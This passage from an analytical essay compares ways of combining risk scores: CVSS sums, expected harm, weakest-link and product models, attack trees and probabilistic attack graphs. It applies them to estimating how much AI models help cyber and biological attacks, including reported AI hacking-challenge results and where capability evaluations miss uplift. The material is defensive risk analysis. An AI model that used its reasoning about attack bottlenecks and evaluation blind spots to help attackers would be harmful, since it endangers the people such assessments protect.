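Ten unconnected minor flaws outscore the working chain under both the sum and the MAGERIT formula. The average and the maximum correctly rank the chain higher, but only because flaw A already has a high score. Both methods give 3.0 to the two minor flaws that together let an attacker take full control of the machine, the same score they give the ten unconnected flaws. None of the methods distinguishes A and B in a chain from A and B on unconnected machines.

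Cheng and colleagues show the same problem on a small network. Two machines are connected in sequence, and an outsider can directly reach only the first. One machine has a flaw that scores 7.6 and the other has a flaw that scores 6.8. Suppose only the machine with the 7.6 flaw holds anything valuable. If it is first, the attacker has to exploit one flaw to compromise it, and if it is second, the attacker has to exploit two. The average is 7.2 and the maximum is 7.6 in both arrangements, because neither calculation includes the position of the flaws. Cheng and colleagues use an attack graph to account for position.

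No set of fixed scores for the parts would solve this. Two flaws that do damage only in combination, much like the two OpenBSD errors, should each score 0 alone, but then the pair also scores 0 under all of these methods. If the analyst instead gives each flaw a 5 so that the pair adds up to 10, every system with only one of them gets 5 points for a harmless flaw.

Addition also fails in the opposite case, where two flaws give an attacker the same access to the same machine. The second flaw adds little to what the attacker can do, but it doubles the sum. The second flaw still matters to the defender, who has to repair both to remove the access.

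### The objection that scores are ranks

It isn't clear what a sum of CVSS scores measures, even when the flaws are unrelated. Jonathan Spring and four colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University criticised the system in *Towards Improving CVSS* (2018) and again in a 2021 article. *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation* (Mell, Spring and colleagues, 2022) summarises the 2021 objections to version 3. An analyst's answers are ordered categories, such as "across a network" and "from a neighbouring network". Version 3 turned these two into 0.85 and 0.62 and put them into an equation, which the critics compared to claiming that "faster + fastest = 6". The specification gave no justification for the numbers or the equation.

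The same objection applies to adding up finished scores. Suppose one system has flaws scored 9 and 2, and another has two flaws scored 6. The sums are 11 and 12, so the second system looks worse. A different scale could rank all these flaws in the same order but score the middle ones 5. The sums would then be 11 and 10, and the first system would look worse. If the scores show only rank, neither scale is more correct than the other, and comparing the sums is meaningless. Averages have the same defect. An advantage of using the maximum is that the system with the highest-ranked flaw gets the higher score on both scales, although the maximum ignores every flaw except the worst.

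Mell and colleagues also offer the closest thing to an official reply. Peter Mell of NIST wrote the report with members of the CVSS working group and Spring, one of the critics. They agree that such arithmetic is invalid in most cases, but consider it acceptable if people use the scores only to rank flaws. On this view, the equation doesn't need a justification if it produces the right ranking.

To test the ranking, twelve members of the working group compared 66 types of flaw that together covered 90 percent of the flaws with version 3.1 scores in the National Vulnerability Database. For each pair, an expert marked one type as equal to the other, more severe, or much more severe. Mell and colleagues merged the answers with a voting procedure and looked for the set of scores closest to CVSS that fitted the merged ranking. The CVSS scores differed from that set by 0.13 points on average and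 0.40 at most, and only one of the 66 types was in the wrong severity band.

This is good evidence that the equation matches its maintainers' judgment. It is weaker evidence about actual harm, because the experts belonged to the group that maintains the system. It also doesn't justify adding scores together. The experts could call one flaw "much" more severe than another, but nobody asked them whether the step from 3 to 4 was as large as the step from 8 to 9. Version 4.0 replaced the equation with expert rankings, which answers the complaint about arithmetic inside the score. The scores are still ranks, though, so adding them up has the same problem.

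The Carnegie Mellon group later proposed a system without scores. *Prioritizing Vulnerability Response* (Spring, Hatleback and colleagues, 2019) argues that a team needs a decision, such as whether to act immediately or at the next scheduled maintenance, and can reach it by answering a few questions in words. Because one patch often repairs several flaws, the paper also considers how to combine them. In its view, there may be no reliable way to work out a patch's priority from the priorities of the flaws it repairs, so it advises teams to answer the questions about the patch as a whole. The university's security coordination centre, CERT/CC, has since added CVSS 4.0's severity bands to the system, but not its numerical scores.

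### When addition is right

Expected harm can be added because it is a quantity with a unit, such as dollars or injuries per year. An expected harm of $200,000 is twice as large as one of $100,000. Suppose a company faces two kinds of attack. Fraudsters make 50 attempts a year to trick staff into sending money, each with a 0.02 chance of success and a loss of $100,000 if it succeeds. Intruders make 10 attempts a year on its online shop, each with a 0.05 chance of success and a loss of $400,000 if it succeeds.

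Fraud: 50 × 0.02 × $100,000 = $100,000 a year

Shop: 10 × 0.05 × $400,000 = $200,000 a year

The total is $300,000 a year. This holds even if both attacks tend to succeed in the same years, because averages add whether or not the events are independent. But the losses have to be separate. If both attacks would destroy the same database, the second success would destroy nothing new, and the sum would be too high.

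The sum is also wrong if one pathway can lead to the other and the analyst doesn't account for it. Suppose each successful fraud also gives the criminals a password that has an even chance of opening the shop's systems. Fraud succeeds once a year on average, so this adds 1 × 0.5 × $400,000 = $200,000, and the true total is $500,000. An analyst who studied the two attacks separately would miss this $200,000, which is as much as the shop's expected loss from direct attacks. Listing "fraud, then the shop" as a third pathway corrects the sum. The accuracy of dollar totals, such as those in some AI risk models, depends on whether the modeller has found such connections.

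Scores can't be added across the steps of a single pathway, because no step has an expected harm of its own. Suppose an attacker makes one attempt a year at a two-step attack, with a 0.5 chance of passing the first step, a 0.1 chance of then passing the second, and a loss of $1 million if both succeed. The expected harm is 0.5 × 0.1 × $1 million = $50,000 a year. Blocking either step prevents all of it. Crediting each step with the $50,000 that blocking it would save, then adding the two, gives $100,000, which is twice the actual expected harm. That total would be correct for two separate pathways with an expected harm of $50,000 each.

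Adding up a model's help with each step goes wrong in the same way. In the earlier example of a project with five required steps, a model raised the chance of passing each step from 0.5 to 0.6. The five gains add up to 50 percentage points, but the project's chance of success rose by less than 5 percentage points.

Some quantities add up along a chain, such as the hours and money an attacker spends on each step. Cheng and colleagues argue that CVSS scores can express how likely an attack is, or how much effort or skill it takes, and that each needs its own arithmetic. Each extra step adds to the attacker's total effort and makes the attack less attractive, whereas summing severity scores makes a system look more dangerous with each extra flaw.

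## Judging a chain by its hardest step

Effort adds up along a chain, but a person who can't do one required step will fail no matter how little time and money the other steps take. Analysts therefore often judge a chain by its bottleneck, the required step that most limits success, and tend to explain this by saying that a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. But people use that saying for two different ideas, which lead to opposite conclusions about what a little AI help can do.

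### Two meanings of "weakest link"

In computer security, "weakest link" usually describes the defender's position. Schneier's preface to *Secrets and Lies* calls security a chain that is "only as secure as the weakest link". The textbook *Invitation to Cybersecurity* explains that this is because attackers take the easiest path. Suppose a house's front door stops nine burglars in ten and its back door stops one in ten. A burglar who tries the back door has a 0.9 chance of getting in, however strong the front door is.

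Hoepman, in *The Weakest Link Fallacy*, objects that well-designed systems are built in layers, not as chains, so a burglar who breaks a lock still has to deal with the alarm. If the chance of avoiding the alarm is 0.2, the back-door burglary succeeds 0.9 × 0.2 = 18 percent of the time. Hoepman is right that one weak part doesn't have to ruin a system, but the saying still works if a "link" means a complete route into the house, including every obstacle along it.

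For the attacker, each route is a chain of required steps. *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (2011), by Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin of the defence company Lockheed Martin, divides a computer intrusion into seven phases, from research on the target to the final theft or damage. An intruder has to get through all seven, so "just one mitigation disrupts the chain", and the attacker's weakest link is the hardest required step.

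The two ideas can be written as rules about the attacker's chance of success:

- Across routes, an attacker who makes one attempt can have the highest chance that any route offers.
- Along one route, the attacker's chance is never higher than the lowest chance among the required steps.

A model can expose a whole system by making one route easy, but making only one step of a route easy may leave the attack almost as unlikely as before. The economist Charles Jones uses both ideas in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). He writes that weak links slow the economic benefits of AI, because rapid growth requires automating most of them, but "may actually speed up the risks", because damage to one link can be very costly. The contrast is fair, but an attack that damages a link also has required steps, some of which may be hard.

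### The minimum and the product

Economists have studied both ideas in a more general form. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, asked how much of a shared good a community gets when its members contribute voluntarily. Economists usually assumed that the contributions add up. Hirshleifer added a best-shot rule, under which only the largest contribution counts, and a weakest-link rule, under which only the smallest does. The weakest-link rule fits cases where each person is responsible for one link of a chain and can spoil the result for everyone.

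In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian applied the three rules to computer systems, using the example of a city wall that protects the city only as well as its lowest point. Varian found that under the weakest-link rule, a system gets less reliable as more people become responsible for it, because a larger group is more likely to include someone who finds the effort very burdensome. Defenders are again in this position, because an attacker can look for the low point.

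The attacker's position is closer to a model in Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*. The space shuttle Challenger had thousands of components, and it exploded because the temperature at launch made one of them, the O-rings, malfunction. Kremer describes production as a series of tasks, each of which a worker may get wrong, and multiplies the results. Expected output is proportional to

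q1 × q2 × … × qn

where each q is the share of its full value that the product keeps, on average, after a worker has done that task. Small differences in skill then have large effects. With ten tasks, workers who each score 0.95 keep 60 percent of the product's value, and workers who each score 0.90 keep 35 percent.

Under Hirshleifer's minimum, improving any task except the worst has no effect, whereas under Kremer's product every improvement has some effect, which is larger if the other tasks are done well. Kremer uses this to explain why firms with skilled staff will pay the most for one more skilled worker. Kremer's model assumes that workers' mistakes are independent and that a firm can't replace one good worker with two mediocre ones. Both assumptions also matter when an AI model helps with a harmful project.

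### An uneven chain

Suppose a project has four required steps. Among people who reach each step, the chance of passing is 0.9 for each of the first three and 0.05 for the fourth. The project succeeds about 3.6 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.05).

| Help from a model | Project's chance of success |
|---|---|
| None | 3.6% |
| The three easy steps become certain | 5.0% |
| The hard step rises from 0.05 to 0.10 | 7.3% |
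| Both | 10.0% |

Doubling the chance of passing the hard step doubles the chance that the whole project succeeds. Perfect help with all the other steps adds 1.4 percentage points, and the total cannot exceed 5 percent without help on the hard step. Help with the easy steps is therefore less useful, but adding up the gains at each step would make it look six times as large, at 30 percentage points against 5.

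The easy steps matter so little here because they had almost no room to improve. Raising a step's chance of success from 0.9 to 1 multiplies the project's chance by 1.11, whereas a step at 0.05 could in principle improve twentyfold. Doubling the chance of any step doubles the project's chance, whether or not that step is the bottleneck. Help with the other steps therefore adds little only if they were already easy without the model.

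In the earlier two-step project, the steps had chances of 0.20 and 0.01. Raising the first to 0.90 multiplies expected harm by 4.5. This help is easy to dismiss as minor because the project's overall chance of success stays below 1 percent, but the increase in expected harm may matter more if one success would be catastrophic.

Some chains have no bottleneck. Four steps that each have a 0.437 probability of success also give a project a 3.6 percent chance of success, but making three of those steps certain would raise that chance to 44 percent. An analyst can't tell which kind of chain a project is from its overall success rate.

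### The argument that hands-on work limits AI help

Hutchins and colleagues made an early version of the bottleneck argument about hacking. They wrote that if intruders acquire a previously unknown way to exploit a flaw but reuse tools that defenders already recognise, this major improvement is "fruitless".

The argument now matters most for biological weapons. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) tries to derive capability thresholds that all developers could share. Its biological half represents an attack as six stages, most of them either mainly informational or mainly hands-on, and multiplies the stages' chances of success. AI models have given the clearest help with informational work. Anterola and colleagues argue that as long as the hands-on stages remain very hard, even very large informational help may not substantially raise the chance that the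 whole project succeeds.

Others dispute how hard the hands-on work is. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, reports that a lack of practical skill remains a significant barrier for non-experts, but it also cites an analysis according to which such barriers are overstated.

*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026), a paper about an AI model for biology, has the opposite emphasis. It cites a 2020 study by Sandberg and Nelson, who showed mathematically, under certain assumptions about attackers, that making several steps easier raises the chance of success because it effectively shortens the chain. The four-step example is consistent with both positions. If three steps become certain to succeed, the project effectively has one step left, but that step still fails 95 times in 100.

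Anterola and colleagues note that sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare that nobody can check a model of them against outcomes, so estimates of how hard each stage is have to come from expert judgment. Most existing tests also measure informational work, and one hands-on stage has no test. The belief that this stage limits the whole is therefore an assumption about the chain's structure, as Anterola and colleagues acknowledge.

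Even if the hands-on stages are as hard as they seem, they limit the risk from help with other stages only if four more conditions hold. The same step must remain the bottleneck, attackers must have no way around it, the steps must not share skills, and attackers must be unable to put the effort they save on other steps into the bottleneck.

#### Whether the bottleneck stays put

Anterola and colleagues say their reassurance holds "only while" the hands-on stages stay hard. They cite systems that plan laboratory work or assist people as they do it, and call the bottleneck "a monitored, time-limited assumption". None of the systems they cite has completed a whole harmful project. The evidence shows that these stages could become easier, but not how fast, because demonstrations by specialists don't measure how often a novice would succeed with the same tools. *AI Security Priorities* (2026),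 a research agenda, recommends more studies of what currently limits attackers and of how new capabilities might remove or shift those limits.

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that, in ordinary jobs, AI is more likely to carry out a step if it already carries out the steps next to it. This may not extend to hands-on work, because a model that can do the previous step still can't pick up a tool.

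As in the two-step project, help that looks minor can matter much more once the hard step gets easier. If another technology raised the probability of completing the hard step in the four-step example from 0.05 to 0.8, the help that had added 1.4 percentage points would add 22. A developer that had judged the help minor and published the model's weights could not withdraw it.

#### Whether attackers can go round it

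Blocking one route can make attackers look for another. *Security Risks of Biometrics* (Schneier, 2005) describes devices that stop thieves from starting a car without its key. Countries where these devices were common, such as Russia, had more carjackings, because the weakest link had moved from the ignition to the driver. Anyone who estimated the risk of car theft from the difficulty of starting the engine would have missed this increase.

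Anterola and colleagues treat two of the six stages as OR-gates, which an attacker can pass by any of several routes, and warn that a single small number for such a stage understates the risk. If the hard step in the four-step example had three independent routes with a 0.05 chance each, and the attacker could try them all, the step would succeed 14 percent of the time. This would raise the project's chance of success from 3.6 percent to about 10 percent. Anterola and colleagues call the number of usable routes a contested expert judgment and don't settle it. The number probably depends on the attacker's resources.

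Attackers can also adapt after a failure, so an obstacle that stops one attempt may not stop the next. Hutchins and colleagues describe a campaign of three attempts over seven months, in which the intruders return after the first failure with a new means of delivery and get past some of the defences that had worked before. The defenders still stop every attempt, but only because they keep updating their measures.

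#### Whether the steps share skills

Skills that several steps share can weaken or strengthen the bottleneck argument. If a model teaches a skill needed for both an easy step and the hard step, it also helps with the hard step, even though a test of the easy step would not show this.

But shared skills can also make help with the easy steps worthless. Suppose 5 people in 100 are experts who pass every step and the other 95 never pass the hard one. Even if everyone were certain to pass the easy steps, only the same 5 people would succeed.

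Anterola and colleagues try to address this by estimating each stage separately for attackers of different skill, assuming they have passed the earlier stages. They leave open whether experts' estimates capture the connections between stages. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, people with basic university training in biology may benefit more than novices because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. The step most likely to stop them may therefore differ from the one that stops a novice.

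#### Whether saved effort can go into the hard step

A model can help with a step it doesn't perform by giving the person more time for that step. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) extends Kremer's model to a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks. When a machine takes over some of the tasks, the worker can spend longer on the rest and do them better. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans gives the example of a lawyer who no longer has to review routine documents and can take more care over strategy.

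Suppose the person in the four-step example has 40 days and each step takes ten days, which leaves time for one attempt at the hard step. If a model does the three easy steps almost instantly, but no more reliably than before, the person can make four attempts at the hard step. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one works is 18.5 percent, and the project's chance of success rises from 3.6 to 13.5 percent. This is a much larger gain than making the easy steps certain would give. Even if each failure ruined the earlier work, the model could redo it almost instantly, and the chance of success over four complete attempts would be similar, at about 14 percent.

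Someone who can't get the necessary equipment, or who repeats the same mistake on every attempt, will do no better with forty days than with ten. Gans and Goldfarb's model of paid work is also theoretical, and they don't measure how much better people do. But a trial that gives everyone the same fixed time for each step can't detect help that frees up time for a harder step.

#### A threshold that counts only the bottleneck

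Anterola and colleagues sketch a biological threshold based on their argument. A model would reach it if simulations showed the chance of success rising by more than a preset factor, such as two, at the 90th percentile of scenarios. The increase would also have to be concentrated in the hands-on stages that currently limit the whole process. They stress that no developer could apply this threshold today, because nobody has yet collected the expert estimates it requires for each stage.

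The condition about hands-on stages would keep developers from reacting to better textbook knowledge that changes nothing in practice. But it is hard to reconcile with the paper's premise that thresholds should reflect expected harm. In the two-step example, a model that raised an informational step from 0.20 to 0.90 would multiply expected harm by 4.5 and still not reach the threshold. If the hands-on step later became easy, the developer would not have learned from this rule that the model was already helping with the other step.

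### Google DeepMind's measure of cost

A bottleneck can also be the step that uses up most of an attacker's resources. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) takes this approach. It argues that the main cyber risk from advanced AI is that it could drastically reduce the resources needed for the stages of an attack that have been slow, expensive or dependent on rare skill. People who previously lacked the resources for complex attacks would then be able to carry them out.

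The framework has four stages. Analysts first collect a "basket" of typical attacks, much as statisticians use a basket of goods to measure inflation. Rodriguez and colleagues chose seven types after studying more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. Analysts then find the bottlenecks in each type, test whether a model lowers the cost of getting past them, and combine the results into a "cost differential score" for the model.

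To check where the bottlenecks were, the team asked ten of Google's offensive security experts about thirteen major attacks since 2010. For each phase of an attack, an expert estimated the days of work and the money needed to repeat that phase. The estimates assumed a security specialist of median skill at Google, working without AI tools. Each expert assessed two attacks, and a second expert's view was available for every case. The team converted working days into dollars at a salary of $500,000 a year and called a phase a bottleneck if it took at least 10 percent of the attack's total resources.

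| Phase of the attack | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of resources |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the attack tools | 9 | 35.9% |
| Researching the target | 7 | 19.2% |
| Carrying out the final objective | 5 | 17.6% |
| Exploiting a flaw | 4 | 9.8% |
| Delivering the tools | 4 | 8.3% |
| Controlling the compromised machines | 3 | 6.4% |
| Installing lasting access | 2 | 3.2% |

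That makes 34 bottlenecks in thirteen attacks, or between two and three per attack. So a bottleneck in this framework is an expensive phase, not necessarily the single step that decides whether the attack succeeds. Under the 10 percent rule, a phase that takes months and almost always works would count as a bottleneck, but one that takes an hour and usually fails would not.

Because the costs of the phases add up, each phase's share of the total shows how much a model could save an attacker. If AI halved the cost of preparing the tools, an average attack would cost about 18 percent less, and an attacker with a fixed budget could afford about 22 percent more attacks. If AI made the installation phase free, the saving would be only 3 percent. This approach also handles saved effort better than a list of fixed probabilities, because the attacker can spend money saved on one phase on another.

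The shares are rough. All thirteen attacks were exceptionally damaging or could have been, so the survey provides little evidence about steps that stop most attackers before they do any harm. A well-paid Google specialist may also struggle with different work than a beginner would. One case can change the averages a lot. The final phase cost $525,000 on average, but $16,500 without the 2020 SolarWinds attack, in which spies got into many organisations through one company's software.

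Rodriguez and colleagues propose measuring how much a model eases a bottleneck by comparing its speed with that of people or ordinary software, and by recording how often it succeeds, how much expertise its user needs and whether it can repeat the task against many targets. Of these measures, they recorded success when they tested Google's experimental Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 unpublished hacking challenges. The model solved 11, including 5 of the 40 rated medium or hard. It solved 40 percent of the challenges about avoiding detection, 30 percent about writing malicious software, 11 percent about gathering information and 6 percent about exploiting flaws.

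The highest success rate was for avoiding detection, which the paper links mainly to the installation and control phases, the two cheapest in the survey. The 30 percent success rate for writing malicious software may matter more, because preparing the tools was the largest expense. Success rates don't measure cost savings, though, and the paper gives no formula for converting them into a cost differential score. A model that solves 30 percent of the challenges could save an expert a lot of time or waste it, depending on how long its work takes to check.

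Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that the model could not give attackers breakthrough capabilities. That conclusion is now out of date. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that AI systems can support attackers at several steps of the chain, and Mythos Preview has since built working attacks that combine several flaws.

Such progress also outdates the survey's shares, because the experts estimated costs without AI. If AI cut the cost of preparing the tools by 90 percent, that phase would shrink to about 5 percent of the new total and no longer count as a bottleneck. The share for research on the target would rise from 19 to 28 percent, even though the research had become no harder. Rodriguez and colleagues plan to keep updating the basket of attacks and the bottlenecks.

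## Attack trees and attack graphs

A step is a bottleneck only if the attacker has no easier alternative, and a list of steps doesn't include the alternatives. Security analysts map these alternatives with attack trees and attack graphs. An attack tree begins with the attacker's goal and breaks it down into actions that would achieve it. An attack graph describes a particular system and links each step an attacker could take there to the steps it makes possible.

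### Attack trees

*Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) explains the method with the example of a safe. The goal at the top of the tree is to open the safe. Below it is an OR-gate with four alternatives: pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or install it badly so that it is easy to open later. One of the branches under learning the combination contains an AND-gate, because an eavesdropper must both listen to the owner and get the owner to say the combination.

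The analyst gives each action at the bottom of the tree a value and passes the values upward. If the values are costs, an OR-gate takes the cost of its cheapest branch and an AND-gate takes the sum of its branches. In Schneier's example, the cheapest attack on a safe that needs no special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to someone who knows the combination. If the safe's owner paid that person enough to raise the necessary bribe to $80,000, the attacker would switch to threats, which cost $60,000. An analyst who looked only at bribery would overestimate how much the pay rise helped.

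Mauw and Oostdijk (2005), in *Foundations of Attack Trees*, worked out which values an analyst can safely pass upward. Each value has its own rule for each gate:

| Value | At an OR-gate | At an AND-gate |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the cheapest attack | Lowest | Sum |
| Least skill that is enough for an attack | Lowest | Highest |
| Greatest possible damage | Highest | Sum |

Under the bottleneck rule, an attack requires as much skill as its hardest required step. The cost of a chain is the sum of the costs of its steps, but costs are never added across alternatives.

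Mauw and Oostdijk require that trees describing the same attacks give the same value. For example, "X, and either Y or Z" describes the same two attacks as "either X and Y, or X and Z". The cost of the cheapest attack meets this requirement, but the cost of defence does not. Suppose blocking X costs 5, blocking Y costs 3 and blocking Z costs 4. In the first tree, the defender can block X for 5. In the second, a defender who deals with each attack separately blocks Y to stop the first attack and Z to stop the second, for a total of 7.

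Probability also fails the test, because the two trees give different results. If X, Y and Z each have a 0.5 chance of success, the first tree gives 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375. The second tree has two attacks with a 0.25 chance each, which the OR formula combines into 0.4375. The first answer is right if X is attempted once and the result applies to both attacks. The second is higher because the OR formula treats X as two independent attempts.

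### Attack graphs

Mauw and Oostdijk's trees leave out the order of the steps, but on a computer network each step changes what the attacker can do next. An attack graph therefore records conditions as well as steps. In FIRST's example of a chain, the graph connects flaw B to flaw A because B provides the ordinary user access that A requires. If the flaws were on unconnected machines, the graph would not connect them.

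The US Department of Defense was modelling attacks as diagrams by the late 1980s, according to Abraham and Nair's *A Predictive Framework for Cyber Security Analytics Using Attack Graphs* (2015). Most analysts drew them by hand, which was slow and led to errors, until tools that generated them automatically appeared in the late 1990s. Sheyner et al. (2002) used model checking, in which a program searches the states that a system can reach. Singhal and Ou explain in *Security Risk Analysis of Enterprise Networks Using Probabilistic Attack Graphs* (2011) that these early methods scaled exponentially with network size because they listed the attack states one by one. Later tools avoid this by assuming that attackers never lose access they have gained.

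MulVAL, the tool that Singhal and Ou use in their report for NIST, starts with facts about each machine, its flaws and the firewall's settings, then applies general rules to those facts. One rule is that an attacker can run code on a machine if the machine has a suitable flaw, the flawed service is running, and the attacker can reach that service. Each conclusion becomes a new fact that may meet a condition of another rule. MulVAL records the links between steps instead of writing out every route, so the graph stays manageable even when there are too many routes to list.

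### A worked example from NIST

An attack graph on its own includes every step that is possible, however unlikely. Wang, Islam and colleagues (2008), in *An Attack Graph-Based Probabilistic Security Metric*, add a probability p to each step, which is the chance that an attacker carries it out once all its conditions hold. The chance P that an attacker gets that far is then:

P(step) = p(step) × P(condition 1) × P(condition 2) × …

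P(condition) = 1 − (1 − P(step 1)) × (1 − P(step 2)) × …

The first formula is an AND-gate over everything the step needs, and the second is an OR-gate over the steps that could produce the same condition.

Singhal and Ou base the probability that an attack on a flaw succeeds on the access complexity metric in version 2 of CVSS. The probability is 0.2 for high complexity, 0.6 for medium and 0.9 for low. In their example, a company has a public web server with a high-complexity flaw that has a CVSS score of 7.6, so an attacker has a 0.2 chance of taking it over. The company's database server has a flaw with a score of 8.5 and a probability of 0.6. If only the web server can reach the database, the attacker has to compromise both, so the chance of taking over the database server is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, which is lower than the chance for the web server even though the database server's flaw has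 a higher score.

Singhal and Ou then add the employees' workstations, which can also reach the database. The workstations' web browser has a flaw with a 0.9 chance of working if an employee opens a harmful page. The chance that an employee visits the attacker's own site is 0.8. If the attacker has taken over the company's web server, there is also a 0.5 chance that an employee picks up the harmful page there. The report gives only the results for this larger network, but its inputs lead to them:

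1. The web server falls with probability 0.2.
2. An employee opens a harmful page on the company's site with probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, and on either site with probability 1 − 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.82.
3. A workstation falls with probability 0.82 × 0.9 = 0.74.
4. The attacker can reach the database if the web server falls (0.2), or if it holds and a workstation falls through the attacker's own site (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.576). The total is 0.776.
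5. The database falls with probability 0.776 × 0.6 = 0.47.

The database's own flaw and score have not changed, but its chance of falling has gone from 0.12 to 0.47. Singhal and Ou also calculated what each of four fixes would achieve:

| Fix | Chance that the database falls | Chance that the web server falls | Chance that a workstation falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 | 0.2 | 0.74 |
| Patch the web server | 0.43 | 0 | 0.74 |
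| Patch the database | 0 | 0.2 | 0.74 |
| Patch the workstations | 0.12 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Block the workstations from the database | 0.12 | 0.2 | 0.74 |

The workstations' figure with the web server patched looks like a mistake. It should be 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, since the database's 0.43 only follows from 0.72.

Patching the web server now does little to protect the database, because the attacker can go through a workstation. In the smaller network, the same patch would have cut the database's risk from 0.12 to zero, and it would do so again once the company had patched the workstations. The value of a patch therefore depends on what else is on the network.

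Patching the database fully protects that machine against the flaws in the example, but it requires taking the database offline for a while and leaves the other machines as exposed as before. Singhal and Ou don't name a best option, because the choice depends on how much each machine matters to the company and how much time its staff have.

### Shared steps and Bayesian networks

The fourth calculation above could not use the simple OR formula because the two routes to the database are not independent. The web server leads directly to the database and is also one way to reach a workstation. The simple formula would give 1 − 0.8 × 0.262 = 0.79 instead of 0.776. The database's risk rounds to 0.47 either way, but the error can be larger in other graphs.

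Matthews, Mace and colleagues (2020), in *Cyclic Bayesian Attack Graphs*, give a case in which the simple formula produces 0.7795 and the correct answer is 0.7104. Their numbers match a shared first step with a 0.8 chance of success, followed by two routes with chances of 0.72 and 0.6:

Simple: 1 − (1 − 0.8 × 0.72) × (1 − 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.7795

Correct: 0.8 × [1 − (1 − 0.72) × (1 − 0.6)] = 0.7104

The simple formula counts the shared step twice, as though an attacker who failed at it on one route could still pass it on the other. A Bayesian network avoids this by giving the shared step a single result that applies to every route using it. The network stores the probability of each step for every combination of results in the steps directly before it. The exact method then adds up the probabilities of every full set of step results in which the attacker succeeds.

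A Bayesian network can treat an attacker's skill in the same way, as a shared cause of success at several steps. In the earlier two-step chain, where half the people were skilled, this gives the correct 0.41 instead of the 0.25 from multiplying the average success rates. Defenders can also update the graph during an attack. If they learn that the web server in NIST's example has been compromised, the estimated risk to the database rises from 0.47 to 0.6.

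The time needed for exact calculation grows quickly with the size of the graph. Matthews and colleagues found that exact calculation on a graph of 24 nodes took about as long as their approximate method on a graph of 11,500 nodes. Three realistic networks with only 10 to 15 machines each produced graphs of 1,053 to 2,341 nodes, which the approximate method processed in 3 to 12 seconds. Its average error was about 0.011, but they compared it with exact answers only on graphs of up to 26 nodes, so the error on large networks is unknown. Other researchers have made exact methods faster by dividing a network into clusters.

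Loops are another difficulty. If an attacker can go from the web server to a workstation and back, a naive calculation would keep raising the probability of both. Wang and colleagues count only the first time an attacker reaches each point. They interpret the result as a share of attackers, so 0.12 for the database would mean that 12 percent of those who attack the network reach it.

### Counting routes and choosing fixes

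Some useful results don't require probabilities. Enoch, Hong and colleagues (2020), in *Composite Metrics for Network Security Analysis*, describe several measures based on routes, including the length of the shortest route, the number of routes and their average length. Their example is a network of seven machines with one flaw each, and the attacker wants the database on machine 7. Enoch and colleagues divide each CVSS base score by ten and use it as a probability. Multiplying along each route gives the last column:

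| Route | Base scores along the route | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Machines 1, 3, 4, 7 | 7.5, 4.3, 2.1, 4.4 | 3.0% |
| Machines 2, 5, 7 | 3.5, 9.3, 4.4 | 14.3% |
| Machines 2, 6, 7 | 3.5, 7.1, 4.4 | 10.9% |

There are three routes, the shortest passes through three machines, and the average length is 3.3. These numbers are easy to explain to a manager, but they don't measure how hard the steps are. A network with ten nearly impossible routes would look worse by route count than one with a single easy route.

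The graph is more useful for finding the smallest set of fixes that blocks every route. Here, patching machine 7 is enough. If the company can't take the database offline, it needs two patches, and patching machines 2 and 4 would work. Their flaws have the lowest scores in the network, 3.5 and 2.1. A team that started with the highest scores would patch the flaws scored 9.3 and 7.5 first, and would then need a third patch to block the remaining route through machines 2 and 6.

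The 3.5 flaw matters because two routes depend on it, whereas the attacker can avoid the 9.3 flaw by using machine 6. If machine 6 didn't exist, patching the 9.3 flaw would close that side of the network just as well. The 3.5 flaw is the kind of minor flaw that Stephens wants teams to give higher priority, and they can use a graph to justify choosing it over thousands of others.

The smallest set of fixes can still be fragile. If a company patched only machine 7, all three routes would reopen as soon as someone found a new flaw there. Wang and colleagues also point out two limits of their earlier work on the cheapest set of fixes, which treated each attack as either impossible or trivial and all critical machines as equally important.

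### Where the numbers and links come from

CVSS metrics are not measured probabilities, and researchers convert them in different ways. Matthews and colleagues give 0.35 to a flaw with high complexity, 0.61 to medium and 0.71 to low. The choice has a large effect on NIST's smaller network, where the attacker has to go through the web server:

| Conversion | Web server | Database flaw | Chance of taking the database |
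|---|---|---|---|
| Singhal and Ou | 0.20 | 0.60 | 12% |
| Matthews and colleagues | 0.35 | 0.61 | 21% |
| Enoch and colleagues | 0.76 | 0.85 | 65% |

Dividing the base score by ten is the hardest conversion to defend, because the score includes the damage a flaw does, and a more damaging flaw is not necessarily easier to exploit. The other conversions are also assumptions. Wang and colleagues define p as the share of attackers who can and will take a step, but the complexity metric does not measure whether they will.

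The ranking of fixes may be more reliable than the probabilities. With Matthews and colleagues' values, the database in NIST's larger network has a 0.44 chance of being compromised. Patching the workstations lowers this to 0.21 and patching the web server lowers it to 0.35, so patching the workstations is still the better choice. But the ranking depends on the 0.8 chance that an employee visits the attacker's site, which isn't a CVSS value. Singhal and Ou suggest getting it from a questionnaire for the network's administrator. If it were 0.2, the database's risk under their own conversion would be 0.21. Patching the web server would then lower the risk to 0.11, slightly better than the 0.12 from patching the workstations.

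The right values also change over time. Abraham and Nair compare two flaws in the same software that score 10.0 and 8.6 for ease of exploitation. The first flaw's score drops to 8.5 because nobody had published working attack code for it, while code for the second was widely available. The second was therefore easier to exploit until someone published code for the first.

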